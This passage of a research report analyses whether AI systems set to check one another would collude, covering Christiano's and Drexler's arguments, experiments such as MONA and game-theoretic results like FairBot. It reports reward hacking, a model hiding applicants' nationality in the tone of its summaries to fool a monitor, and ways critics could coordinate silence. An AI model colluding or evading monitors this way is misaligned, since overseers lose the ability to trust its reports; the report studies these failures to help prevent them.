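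The losses of real neural networks aren't convex, either. Christiano treats this as a separate problem and assumes that designers solve it well enough. In an aside, though, he says that very long training of very flexible models might produce something like genes, pieces of the model that distort training so that they survive.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners meant to optimize only their current performance would sacrifice some of it to improve their future performance. In one test, the learner had to predict two random quantities whose average was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. As Christiano's argument implies, plain stochastic gradient descent did not exploit this effect. In another test, the learner played a prisoner's dilemma against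 its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its current reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by a full point. A simple reinforcement learning method that counted only the current reward learned to defect.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added a second layer of selection. They trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, this often produced learners that cooperated with their future selves, although each learner's own training was as short-sighted as before. Developers who keep whichever version of a model does best in a long trial apply a similar kind of selection, so looking only at the innermost training method isn't enough.

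Rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another, nearly eliminated the problem in these tests. Rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where the same kind of selection had made users' interests drift faster.

Christiano had also wondered about temporal difference learning, a family of methods that update running estimates of how valuable states or actions are, but saw no obvious reason for extra concern. Krueger and colleagues tested one of these methods, Q-learning, with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Its estimates therefore credited each move with the effects of the previous one.

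Separate learners can similarly spend most of their time cooperating without any plan, threat or message. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analysed pairs of simple Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma. While both cooperate, each records a high value for cooperation. When one tries defecting and gets a higher reward, the other soon defects too, and the recorded value of defection falls. Neither then tries cooperation often enough to learn that it would now be poorly rewarded, so the recorded value of cooperation stays high and both return to it. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) adds that this analysis assumes extremely small learning steps, and that its predictions can differ substantially from simulations with larger steps.

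These results are consistent with the regret bound. The bound rules out sustained cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, because a learner that kept cooperating would lose a fixed amount each round compared with defecting against the same moves. The Q-learners don't meet the bound because they update their estimate only for the action they took. Banchio and Mantegazza found that the effect disappears if the learners explore carefully, model what the other action would have earned, or update all their estimates at the same speed.

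*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) supports the same conclusion for bandit algorithms, which also learn only from the payoffs of the actions they choose. Two identical bandit algorithms with no randomness always collude in the long run, while a broad class of algorithms that keep choosing partly at random never do. Short-sightedness therefore doesn't prevent collusion unless the learner also has good information about what the alternative would have earned. Designers of AI checks can often provide this information, for example by scoring both of the verdicts a reviewer could have given.

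### Design choices that make collusion harder

*On heterogeneous objectives* then lists several design choices, most of which Drexler had also suggested. Christiano regards them as useful extra protection but puts more weight on the regret argument.

Designers can break decision-making into small pieces. If an agent cares only about its next payoff, each decision in effect comes from a separate agent. Any collusion would have to be among these tiny agents, and none of them can carry out a complicated plan or wait for a favour in return. Designers can also avoid giving goals to an agent's internal processes. An agent with inner drives might adopt a false belief to bind itself to a course of action, but if its thinking is act-based throughout, no part of it has a reason to do this.

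Designers also have some control over decision theory, because they choose what training selects for. They could avoid logical decision theories and use ones that are easier to analyse. According to *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, which studies approval-directed agents when others can predict their choices, two decision theories guide such an agent, the one it uses to pursue a high score and the one its overseer uses to work out that score. If designers changed only the agent's theory, the overseer's ratings might still reward cooperation.

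Designers can train against collusion by putting a system in situations where it would predictably collude and rewarding it for refusing. Christiano accepts that people may struggle to invent situations that would convince a sophisticated system, or to recognise hidden collusion. He suggests that other AI systems could help. This only works if the helpers don't collude with the system being trained, so designers would need some systems they already had good reason to trust.

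Designers can also give two learners nearly opposed goals. The learners then have little to gain by working together, though they could still gain something if they can interfere with the set-up.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to *AGI ruin*, Christiano argued that developers can search until they find a system that raises compelling objections to another's proposals. Realistic plans mostly don't rely on giving AI systems an incentive to oppose one another, he wrote. He accused Yudkowsky of switching between two claims, that AI systems will cooperate and that the behaviour developers can select for won't work as a check. Yudkowsky's argument needs both claims, so refuting either one defeats it. Christiano also doubted that early cooperation between AIs would involve reading one another's code, since they would probably be too messy to understand except by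 watching what they do.

Selection answers the claim that a critic would never learn to criticise, because developers who can recognise a good objection can keep the critics that produce one. This works far less well when developers can't understand the plan and can't tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

### Agents that fall outside the argument

Christiano limits his argument in *On heterogeneous objectives* to act-based agents. He is most pessimistic about combining goal-directed agents when they can influence the design of the system they belong to. He thinks combining them would make sense only for someone who believed that at least one of them shared human values, and even then the compromise they reached would be hard to predict. He didn't think anyone was seriously proposing to do it.

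His other caveat was that optimization might produce optimizers. If the simplest way to do well at many tasks is to be a sophisticated agent with a decision theory that permits collusion, a search for good performance could find such an agent, even though the search itself has no tendency to collude. Christiano considered this a failure of optimization that wouldn't happen in the convex case or with good enough techniques, and he saw little reason to expect it. If it did happen, he thought, collusion would be only part of the problem, because developers probably couldn't control the agent's values either. For example, they might get an AI that valued hamburgers and did its work only because they gave it hamburgers in return.

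He has since made a concession that gives this caveat more weight. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he agrees that training a system to maximize a reward doesn't generally make it motivated by the reward. He adds that, above some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of motives would score well in training in order to keep their influence. A reviewer might therefore report every flaw during training because it cares about accuracy, or because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Either reviewer would satisfy the regret bound in every round of training, but the bound doesn't cover what it does once training stops.

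### Short-sighted training in practice

The most direct test of act-based training for language models is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The paper is about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses an early action to set up a later one and earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the expected total of later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", chooses the action that maximizes rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent gets its foresight from the overseer, much as in Christiano's approval-directed agents, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as a similar idea. They prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence its present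 rewards, including the approval, but no incentive to influence later ones.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments closely resembles collusion against a monitor. A language model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it after reading only the rewritten text. The data were built so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A separate model penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then used the tone to make its decision. The monitor almost never penalised these summaries. With MONA, the model had the same rewards and monitor, but it learned no such code and scored about as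 well as was possible without knowing the nationality.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, while MONA produced programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests. A third experiment used a small grid where an agent could block a camera and then score twice. Heath (2026) rechecked the released data for this grid in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In that data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA.

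MONA depends heavily on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the actual result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job, and the hidden code came back. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would act on the nationality, even though the frozen model wasn't learning and had no stake in the result. This supports Christiano's requirement that long-term considerations enter only through human judgment. It also shows that a system can learn to exploit a partner that gains nothing, so designers can't rule out hidden coordination just by removing the partner's incentive.

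Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes is harder to provide. Heath replaced the grid's perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's runs had at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, so the agent may not have had enough time to learn.

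MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. A model can still write a program that recognises the expected tests and prints the answers. An overseer must therefore choose steps short enough to judge, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that this could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems. The definition of an act-based agent on Arbital has the same difficulty. A person watching a chess program may have preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop or winning the game, and Christiano admits that he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line between narrow and broad preferences.

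Act-based agents also lose some performance, because they have only as much foresight as the people who judge them. Christiano hopes those people can take days over a decision and use other AI systems to help. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, and AlphaGo would probably never have learned it under MONA, because no overseer would have approved it.

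Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct those systems' reward hacks. They wrote in January 2025 that developers were increasingly using reinforcement learning over many steps to train systems based on language models. This general remark doesn't establish how any particular agent learned, but it describes the opposite of Christiano's condition. An agent rewarded at the end of a long task learns to choose early actions for their later effects. If another AI system takes part in the task, those effects include that system's actions. Christiano's condition probably no longer describes such agents, and a developer who set several of them to check one another would be closer to the arrangement Christiano warned against.

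It may still describe some of the systems that do the checking. Developers can train a reviewer by scoring each verdict separately, even if the agent it reviews learned from week-long projects. The regret argument then applies only to the reviewer, but the agent can't collude without the reviewer's cooperation. However, the agent might still learn to manipulate the reviewer, as the loan model did with its frozen partner. And if developers made the reviewer by adapting a model already trained on long tasks, it might keep any goals it had learned there.

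## Drexler's case that collusion can be prevented by design

Drexler's argument is about how designers arrange AI systems, whereas Christiano's depends on how developers train each one. Drexler supposes that any component might have an incentive to deceive people and to help other components do so, and asks what arrangement would make the deception fail. His answer fills about three pages of *Reframing Superintelligence*. He revised those pages for the 2022 post that Yudkowsky answered, and again for *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In the latter, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even "the most self-interested superintelligent AI".

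Drexler assumes that developers can build systems that answer questions at a superintelligent level, and that they can control what information reaches those systems in training and in use. The second assumption seems reasonable for a program running on its owners' computers, because the program receives only the inputs they connect to it. If both assumptions hold, he thinks people could get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them.

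### Six pairs of conditions

The 2019 version lists five conditions that help collusion and five contrasting ones that disrupt it. The 2022 version adds a pair about communication. The table uses Drexler's conditions with cases that are not his, all involving AI critics checking a chemical plant designed by another AI system.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | Few systems: one critic checks the design | Many systems: twenty critics check it |
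| **Defectors** | Partial collusion is enough: the engineers build the plant if most critics approve | Collusion fails unless it is complete: the engineers stop if any critic demonstrates a serious flaw |
| **Similarity** | Shared histories and objectives: the critics are copies of the system that designed the plant | Different histories, opposed objectives: different companies trained the critics, and rewarded them for finding flaws |
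| **Communication** | Free: every system can message every other | Constrained: a critic receives the drawings and can write only to the engineers |
| **Repetition** | Repeated decisions that others can observe: the same critics read one another's verdicts every week | Single decisions that others mostly can't observe: a critic judges one design, then restarts with no memory of it |
| **Knowledge** | Common knowledge of these circumstances: every critic knows who the others are and how the engineers use their verdicts | No such shared knowledge: a critic can't tell how many others there are, or whether the design is real or a test |

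Some of these conditions remove what made collusion possible in earlier examples. The two checkers in the repeated game could keep each other silent because each could punish a report in later rounds. A critic can't punish anyone if it has no memory and never sees the others' verdicts. Limits on communication also stop critics from negotiating.

The last pair concerns common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Two critics might both be willing to hide a flaw, but if neither knows that the other is willing, each takes a risk by keeping quiet.

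Letting one objection stop a project can block sound designs. If each of twenty honest critics wrongly objects to 2% of sound designs, and their mistakes are independent, about a third of sound designs will draw at least one objection (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The engineers must check each objection themselves or find other systems to check it. That is practical when a critic can point to a valve that will burst, but much harder when the objection is as complicated as the design.

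### Why practical designs might favour the second column

Drexler thinks developers would have other reasons to choose most of the conditions that disrupt collusion. Developers who want good answers will have several different systems propose alternatives and use different critics to catch bad ones. These competing proposers and critics have different and often opposed objectives. Keeping connections between components sparse avoids unwanted dependencies. Applying a fixed model to one problem after another gives stable results and leaves the model with no history to act on. Systems that solve different problems need different information, so developers have no reason to tell all of them everything.

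The lack of a shared clock can also help prevent collusion, because it makes it harder for separate systems to act at the same moment. According to the 2022 post, engineers must withhold a shared clock if they want a computation to give exactly the same result each time they run it.

Drexler's wording became a little more cautious over time. In 2019, Drexler wrote that any one of several diverse critics "could" disrupt a deception, and headed the final part of the argument "Collusion is fragile and easily disrupted". The later versions change "could" to "might" and drop that heading, but they keep the claim that designers can "readily" avoid collusion.

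*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), published four years before *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains how developers might control what an AI system knows. (MDL stands for minimum description length.) Drexler proposes that they use a capable AI system to produce the smallest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects. Shrinking the program removes most facts, because they take up space and a good learner can acquire them later. The developers then teach each copy only what it needs for a particular job. They restart it from a saved checkpoint after every task so that it can't accumulate information from one task to the next. They can also remove its ability to learn once they have finished teaching it.

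Even a superintelligent learner would not know Chinese vocabulary unless somebody supplied it, because the words depend on historical accidents that reasoning alone cannot reconstruct. A system could in principle be superhuman at designing hypersonic aircraft and know nothing about human language or politics. It would then lack much of the information it would need to plan against people.

Drexler acknowledges limits to this method. It may be extremely hard to judge what a system could infer from ordinary information about the world, and specialists that are safe individually could be dangerous in combination. The method also assumes that AI systems become able to improve AI before they become dangerous agents. Otherwise, the system that does the shrinking might leave something harmful in the result. Drexler suggests that developers who suspect this could restart from an earlier, harmless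 checkpoint.

Developers have mostly done the opposite, training large models on as much text as they can collect. Drexler had partly allowed for this by 2019. He observed that Google's translation systems learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs and would benefit from knowing about almost everything, yet they only translated. A system with broad knowledge can therefore still have a narrow task. That is a fair point, but it weakens his sixth disrupting condition, because a critic trained on a wide range of text may know a good deal about how people use AI critics, even if nobody tells it about its own situation.

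The condition about repetition is now easier to meet for some AI systems than for others. A model that reads a document and returns a verdict can start afresh each time, but an agent that spends a week building software has to remember its earlier work. Developers can still impose Drexler's conditions on the critics, but they can't count on ordinary engineering to produce them for the planners.

### One working design against a universal claim

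Drexler argues that a single arrangement that resists collusion is enough to refute the claim that collusion is inevitable. In his 2022 afterword, he concludes that critics therefore can't refute him by describing a similar arrangement that would fail. Similarly, the collapse of one bridge doesn't show that nobody can build one that stands.

In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler calls alignment an engineering task, an attempt to make something rather than to understand something that already exists. An engineer can ignore any number of bad designs as long as one good design is available.

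Drexler's logic is valid, but his claim that some arrangement of superintelligent systems would resist collusion still needs support. Producing one would be the simplest proof, and he has not done so. He lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion and argues that designers could create them together, but systems in an arrangement that met all six might still collude.

Some objections also apply to more designs than Drexler's afterword suggests, and their force depends on how many they affect. If only some language models share their training text, designers can use others. But if every model good enough for the work had to learn from much the same text, no useful design could meet one of his conditions. Designers must also be able to tell which arrangements work. If one arrangement in a hundred resisted collusion but nobody could identify it, it would be of little practical use.

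Yudkowsky had already given up the universal claim, so Drexler's argument refutes something that his best-known opponent doesn't defend. The narrower claim is that no useful design within reach would work. Drexler's argument bears on that claim only to the extent that developers can create his conditions for superintelligent systems.

Adam Jermyn, who commented on the 2022 post, thought the there-exists standard was unhelpful for a different reason. People have to decide which research to pursue, so they need to know how likely an approach is to succeed. Drexler agreed that they should weigh this, and added that they should first ask whether two approaches compete at all. Preventing collusion and making individual systems more trustworthy complement each other, since a group is better when its components are at least partly trustworthy.

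Drexler also thought the neglect of his approach strengthened the case for investing in it. In 2022 he went through a survey of more than twenty research groups and found none clearly pursuing it. His argument seems right for the first few researchers, who may learn a lot with little effort because hardly anybody has studied the approach. It is a weaker reason to put most of the field's effort there, because researchers who work on it have less time for other approaches.

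Another commenter doubted that beliefs about impossibility had caused the neglect, and suggested that people avoid an empty research area because working there is lonely and brings few citations. Drexler agreed that neglect leads to more neglect in this way, but maintained that claims of impossibility had started it. He thought the neglect was already past its worst, because interest in designs with many components was growing.

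Drexler also anticipated the reply that it would be safer to assume AI systems always collude. He objected that this assumption would lead people to give up a protection that might work. He is right if people would deploy the same system with or without the checks. But trusting the checks might lead people to deploy a more dangerous system, and then the pessimistic assumption would have protected them.

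### When silence stops paying

An example, which is this report's and not Drexler's, shows how the conditions interact. Twenty systems can each report a flaw or stay silent. If all twenty stay silent, the flaw stays hidden and each system gains 10 points. If any system reports it, every silent system loses 10 points. A system that reports gains 1 point whatever the others do.

Let q be the chance that the other nineteen all stay silent. Silence is then worth 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 to the remaining system, which is more than 1 only if q is above 0.55.

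| The nineteen other systems | Chance that all stay silent | Expected value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 95% likely each | 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.38 | −2.5 |
| Independent, 99% likely each | 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83 | 6.5 |
| Perfectly correlated, 95% likely | 0.95 | 9 |

A system facing nineteen independent others does better by reporting if each is 95% likely to stay silent, but by joining them if each is 99% likely to. At 99%, it would take at least sixty others to bring the chance that all stay silent below 0.55 and make reporting the better choice. If the others are copies that all make the same choice, adding more of them doesn't lower that chance.

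The payoffs matter at least as much. For a gain G, a loss L and a reward r for reporting, silence has the higher expected payoff if q is above (L + r)/(G + L). If G and L are both 10, raising r from 1 to 5 raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.75. But if r stays at 1 and G rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.011. Nineteen independent others would then each need to be only about 80% likely to stay silent, because 0.8¹⁹ is about 0.014. If the prize is control of the world's resources, no plausible number of critics will deter a system that seeks it and expects the others to join.

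Drexler can answer that most components need not want such a prize. He argues that pursuing long-term power brings no net benefit in a task of limited scope and duration, so developers can use training to remove the tendency as a waste of resources. That may be true of the training objective, but it is uncertain whether the trained system shares that objective, and the same uncertainty limited Christiano's argument.

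The example also treats the probabilities as fixed, whereas smart systems would base their choices on what they expect the others to do. Each system does best by doing what it expects of the others, so universal reporting and universal silence are both equilibria. The tipping point is a belief that each of the nineteen others is about 96.9% likely to stay silent. A system that is slightly less confident than this has a reason to report, and others that foresee this have even less reason to trust it. Slightly higher confidence has the opposite effect.

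Limits on communication and shared knowledge could be the most important safeguard here, since they make it hard for a system to become that confident about nineteen unfamiliar systems. Drexler considers a worst case in which nearly isolated superintelligences infer that others like themselves exist, and all follow a decision theory that favours collusion. He replies that systems so good at inference would also infer that unlike systems exist, including adversarial judges, and would recognise that deception was risky or infeasible. This reply works only if the judges really are adversarial, because a system that correctly inferred that every judge was willing to collude would conclude that deception was safe.

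One commenter used politics to argue that large numbers can help conspirators. Citing the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, the commenter said that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that deliberate diversity can almost guarantee that AI systems fail to align with one another. The commenter then acknowledged that there were examples on both sides.

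The two cases differ in Drexler's second condition, because a cover-up needs everyone to stay silent while a coup needs only enough supporters. Suppose a coup takes five members and each person near the ruler is independently 20% likely to join. The chance of finding five is about 3% in a circle of ten and 98% in a circle of fifty. More critics therefore help people when one report can expose a plot, but more systems could be dangerous if a handful could seize control openly. A majority vote among critics has a similar weakness. If each of twenty critics is 95% likely to overlook a flaw on purpose, the majority will almost certainly approve the flawed work.

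### Copies, isolation and shared training

One of Jermyn's more specific objections was that copies of a system have no reason to defect against each other if their decision theory treats a copy's choice as linked to their own. He said that developers don't know how to build systems that would treat a copy as an unrelated system, and that collusion between copies seemed reasonably likely.

Drexler granted that copies of an AI system always "collude" in the trivial sense that they give identical answers to identical inputs, and that they might also support one another's deceptions when their inputs differ. Designers must therefore sometimes count several copies as a single source of information. He also suggested denying copies a communication channel, so they can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge, and a clock, so they can't easily time their actions. Auditors, he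 added, can repeatedly restart an offline copy from a checkpoint, changing the circumstances each time to see what it does.

Such auditing could detect even rare deception. If a system that can't tell tests from real work helps with a deception in 1% of cases, 300 independent trials have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But if it recognises the tests, they may never catch it. Drexler's main answer was that proposers, critics and auditors need not be copies of one another. He added that many plans for aligning AI rely on people trusting a single system or a collection of its copies, which he considered strictly riskier.

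Jermyn also doubted that designers could restrict communication, because he expected developers to connect many models to the internet, where the models could earn the most money. Drexler answered that, at most, one of his six mechanisms might fail for some channels with flawed security. His reply is stronger for AI systems that critique plans than for those that write them, since a critic can work offline even if the planner cannot. But the critic must still read the plan, and a clever planner could hide a message in it.

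Drexler expects exchanges between components to expose information that people can use. He thinks capable AI systems could probably interpret and explain messages between other systems, whether the messages are words or lists of numbers, but that it would be unwise to rely on this. He treats the problem of training systems not to hide messages as unsolved, calling it an interesting question.

The remaining objection was that large language models share a great deal of knowledge, because they learn from a large part of everything people have written. Drexler again replied that for some models, one of the six mechanisms would contribute nothing. But his condition is about strategically relevant facts, and many of those arise only after training. Engineers can choose not to tell critics how many of them are reading a design, or whether the design is a test. Shared training could still help critics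 guess what the others will do. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station without having agreed on it, and two models trained on the same text might settle on an unspoken rule in a similar way.

Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, since losing one protection out of six may still leave enough to prevent collusion. But several protections may fail together. To save time and money, a developer might make the planner and critics from copies of one large model, connect them to the internet and let them keep notes on a long project. That arrangement would put similarity, communication, repetition and shared knowledge all in the first column of the table. Drexler's argument still holds, because designers could choose otherwise, but the chance that collusion is prevented in practice depends on how often they do.

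### Systems too weak to matter

Drexler quotes an objection to dividing intelligence among separate services. The services may lack whatever makes intelligence powerful, in which case they don't matter, or one of them may have enough of it to raise the whole problem of alignment by itself. He replies that the objection confuses his proposal to organise AI as services with his argument about collusion, which puts no limit on how intelligent each system is. He makes a similar point about the open agency architecture, which specifies roles rather than the systems that fill them, so a system assigned one role need not be competent only in that role. One powerful model could plan while a different but equally powerful model criticised the plan.

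Yudkowsky had also asked what anyone could do with relatively weak systems before stronger ones destroyed the world. Drexler called this the key question. He thought systems that Yudkowsky would call weak could still excel at engineering, strategic planning and simulated contests between attackers and defenders, as long as each task had limits on time and resources. People could use them to build strong defences before a hostile superintelligence appeared. The defenders would move first and could gather as many physical resources as they needed while restricting what a later adversary could obtain, so the adversary's plans would have limited effect.

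Preventing collusion would be only one part of that strategy. People would also have to get the useful systems first, agree on what to build, and deploy it quickly at very large scale. One commenter accepted that such systems could do enough, but doubted that careful developers would find them before less careful ones built a more integrated and dangerous system.

In *Book Review*, a review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) also saw pressure to build agents. He expected that somebody would eventually build an agent that could act on its plans, because it would achieve more than a service that only suggests plans for people to review. He also wondered whether training in simulated worlds might produce agents more easily than services, much as evolution gave people drives along with intelligence. Even choosing what to read or whose advice to seek may require something like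 agency. According to Alexander, Drexler disagreed about the pressure to build agents. Alexander said he didn't understand why, and he reached no firm conclusion.

Developers now train many agents for long tasks, as Alexander's argument would predict. Drexler's scheme can accommodate them, since it has specialised agents carry out plans while other systems do the monitoring. But for a developer who already has an agent that can do the whole job, dividing the work this way costs more and takes longer.

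## Proofs that rational agents can cooperate

Game theorists and computer scientists have proved that self-interested players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly, can read each other's code, or reason in the same way. These proofs are the closest results to the theorem Drexler asked for. The same mathematics describes collusion between the two AI checkers, where cooperating means staying silent about the other's flaw and defecting means reporting it.

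### Patient players

The agents in Christiano's cookie game meet every day, see what happened the day before and don't know of any last day. Suppose each tolerates the other's thefts until the other interferes with one of its own. From then on it stops stealing and blocks every theft. Collusion earns each agent 1 point a day. An agent that cheats earns 2 points once and 0 afterwards. If δ is again the weight that each gives to the next round, collusion is at least as good when

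1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat behind this arrangement is believable. Once both agents have stopped stealing, neither gains by starting again alone, because the theft would fail and it would lose 2 points.

The weight δ combines how much an agent cares about tomorrow with how likely the game is to continue. If an agent cares about both days equally but designers end the game each night with probability 0.6, δ is 0.4 and this kind of collusion fails. It also fails if both agents know which day is the last. They have nothing to lose by interfering on that day, so tolerating each other the day before gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Slow detection also makes collusion harder. If an agent takes k days to notice that its partner is cheating, the cheat earns 2 points on each of those days, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. For a delay of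 a week, δ must be at least 0.906.

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to almost any game that the same players repeat. It got its name because game theorists widely knew the result in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. A player's secure level is the payoff it can guarantee itself even when all the others do their worst. According to the theorem, sufficiently patient players can reach in equilibrium any average payoffs that some pattern of play produces and that give each player more than its secure level. In the proof, the players follow a pattern that produces those payoffs, and if one of them departs from it, the others hold that player down to its secure level. A patient player would lose more from the long punishment than it would gain from briefly departing.

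An agent in the cookie game can always secure 0 by never stealing. The equilibria therefore include both agents stealing every day, A stealing daily and B every other day, each stealing once a year, and neither ever stealing. The agents would have to settle on one of these, and bargaining can break down when each side hides what it would accept.

Designers can also rule out some collusion by raising an agent's secure level. Suppose people guarantee an agent 1.5 points a day for refusing to collude, and the other agent can't take this away. No equilibrium can then leave the first agent with less than 1.5, so daily theft that gives each agent 1 point is no longer an equilibrium. As with rewards for informers, the guarantee only works if the agent expects people to be able to keep it.

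### Programs that read each other's code

Collusion through repetition needs memory, which designers can remove by restarting a system after each task. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players can get the same result in a single round if each hands over a computer program that will choose its move. Each program can read the others before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so no player can gain by submitting a different one. In the checkers' game, both players might submit this program:

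*If the other program is identical to this one, stay silent. Otherwise, report.*

The two texts match, so both programs stay silent and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program reports. The player who changed its program then gets at most 1 point.

Tennenholtz used the same idea to prove a folk theorem for games played only once. Each player submits the same program, which lists the moves everyone is supposed to make and, for each player, the moves the others can use to hold that player to its secure level. The program compares its own text with every other program and punishes the owner of any that differs. Any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its secure level can therefore arise in a program equilibrium.

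The players need no patience here, because they can see a planned betrayal in the code before anyone moves, so restarting the systems would not prevent this kind of collusion. But the proof assumes that the program a player discloses is the one that will run, which in effect gives every player a perfect way to commit. Tennenholtz also used a programming language without loops, so that every program was sure to finish.

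van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the concept to a 1988 article by the decision theorist J. V. Howard, and the economist Preston McAfee had described much the same program in 1984. It is very fragile. One player might write "if the programs differ, report; otherwise, stay silent", which means the same thing, and the two programs would report each other. An extra space would have the same effect.

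Matching only part of a rival's code is no safer. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibrium at Carnegie Mellon University, described an early programming tournament to Daniel Filan (2026) in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP. Some entries decided whether to cooperate by checking a rival's code for a particular word. As Oesterheld recalls, the winner contained the word and defected anyway. Filan entered a later tournament that allowed three programs per person, and realised afterwards that he should have submitted two that cooperated only with his third and defected against everyone else's.

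Programmers can make their programs match by agreeing on the text in advance, but copies of one AI model match without any agreement. Even this fragile result is therefore relevant when a developer uses the same model to write plans and to check them. It gives much less reason to expect collusion between different companies' models.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A more robust program would respond to what the other program is going to do, regardless of how that program is written. This is difficult because the other program may be doing the same. If each program copies the other's move, mutual silence and mutual reporting are both consistent outcomes. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent.

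*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) got round this with mathematical proof. Christiano and Yudkowsky, who disagree about collusion, were two of its six authors. The paper's program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also be used to express statements about programs and proofs.

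Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Andrew Critch, then a researcher at MIRI, asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. He reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) that none of them got it right at first. Most expected both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

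The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Write □P for "P has a proof in arithmetic". If one can prove in arithmetic that □P implies P, then one can also prove P itself. Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. One can prove each of these lines in arithmetic:

1. □B → A, and □A → B. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
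2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). From a proof of both statements one can extract a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the argument to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

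Löb's theorem has a short proof. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Logicians can construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose that S has a proof. Then "if S has a proof, then P" also has a proof. So does "S has a proof", because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that we can write out in arithmetic. These two proofs combine into a proof of P, and by line 4 a proof of P implies P. Therefore, if S has a proof, then P. This is what S states, so the argument is a proof of S. Since S has a proof, P follows.

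Cooperation also depends on players being unable to do better by defecting, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) addresses in a separate step. If the other program is going to defect, FairBot can't prove that it will cooperate, provided the axioms of arithmetic don't lead to false conclusions. FairBot then defects too, and the player who submitted the other program gets 1 point instead of 3.

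The result depends on which move needs a proof. Suppose each checker reported if it found a proof that the other would report, and stayed silent otherwise. Replacing "cooperates" with "reports" in the five lines proves that both report, even though their default is silence. This small change in the rule reverses the FairBots' outcome, although both pairs of programs can read and reason equally well.

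FairBots don't have to be identical to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that they do so when written in different programming languages, and often when they search for proofs from different axioms. FairBot's weakness, from its owner's point of view, is that it cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone. A variant called PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot is allowed to assume that arithmetic is consistent when it looks for this second proof. Without that assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot's own search would fail against such an opponent, so it wouldn't cooperate with FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. If AI systems checked each other this way, a system that covered for everyone would get no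 cover in return.

Barasz and colleagues also tried to define what would make one program of this type the best possible, but found obstacles to several natural definitions. Even ideal reasoners would therefore have no obvious single program to converge on.

### Limits on proof length

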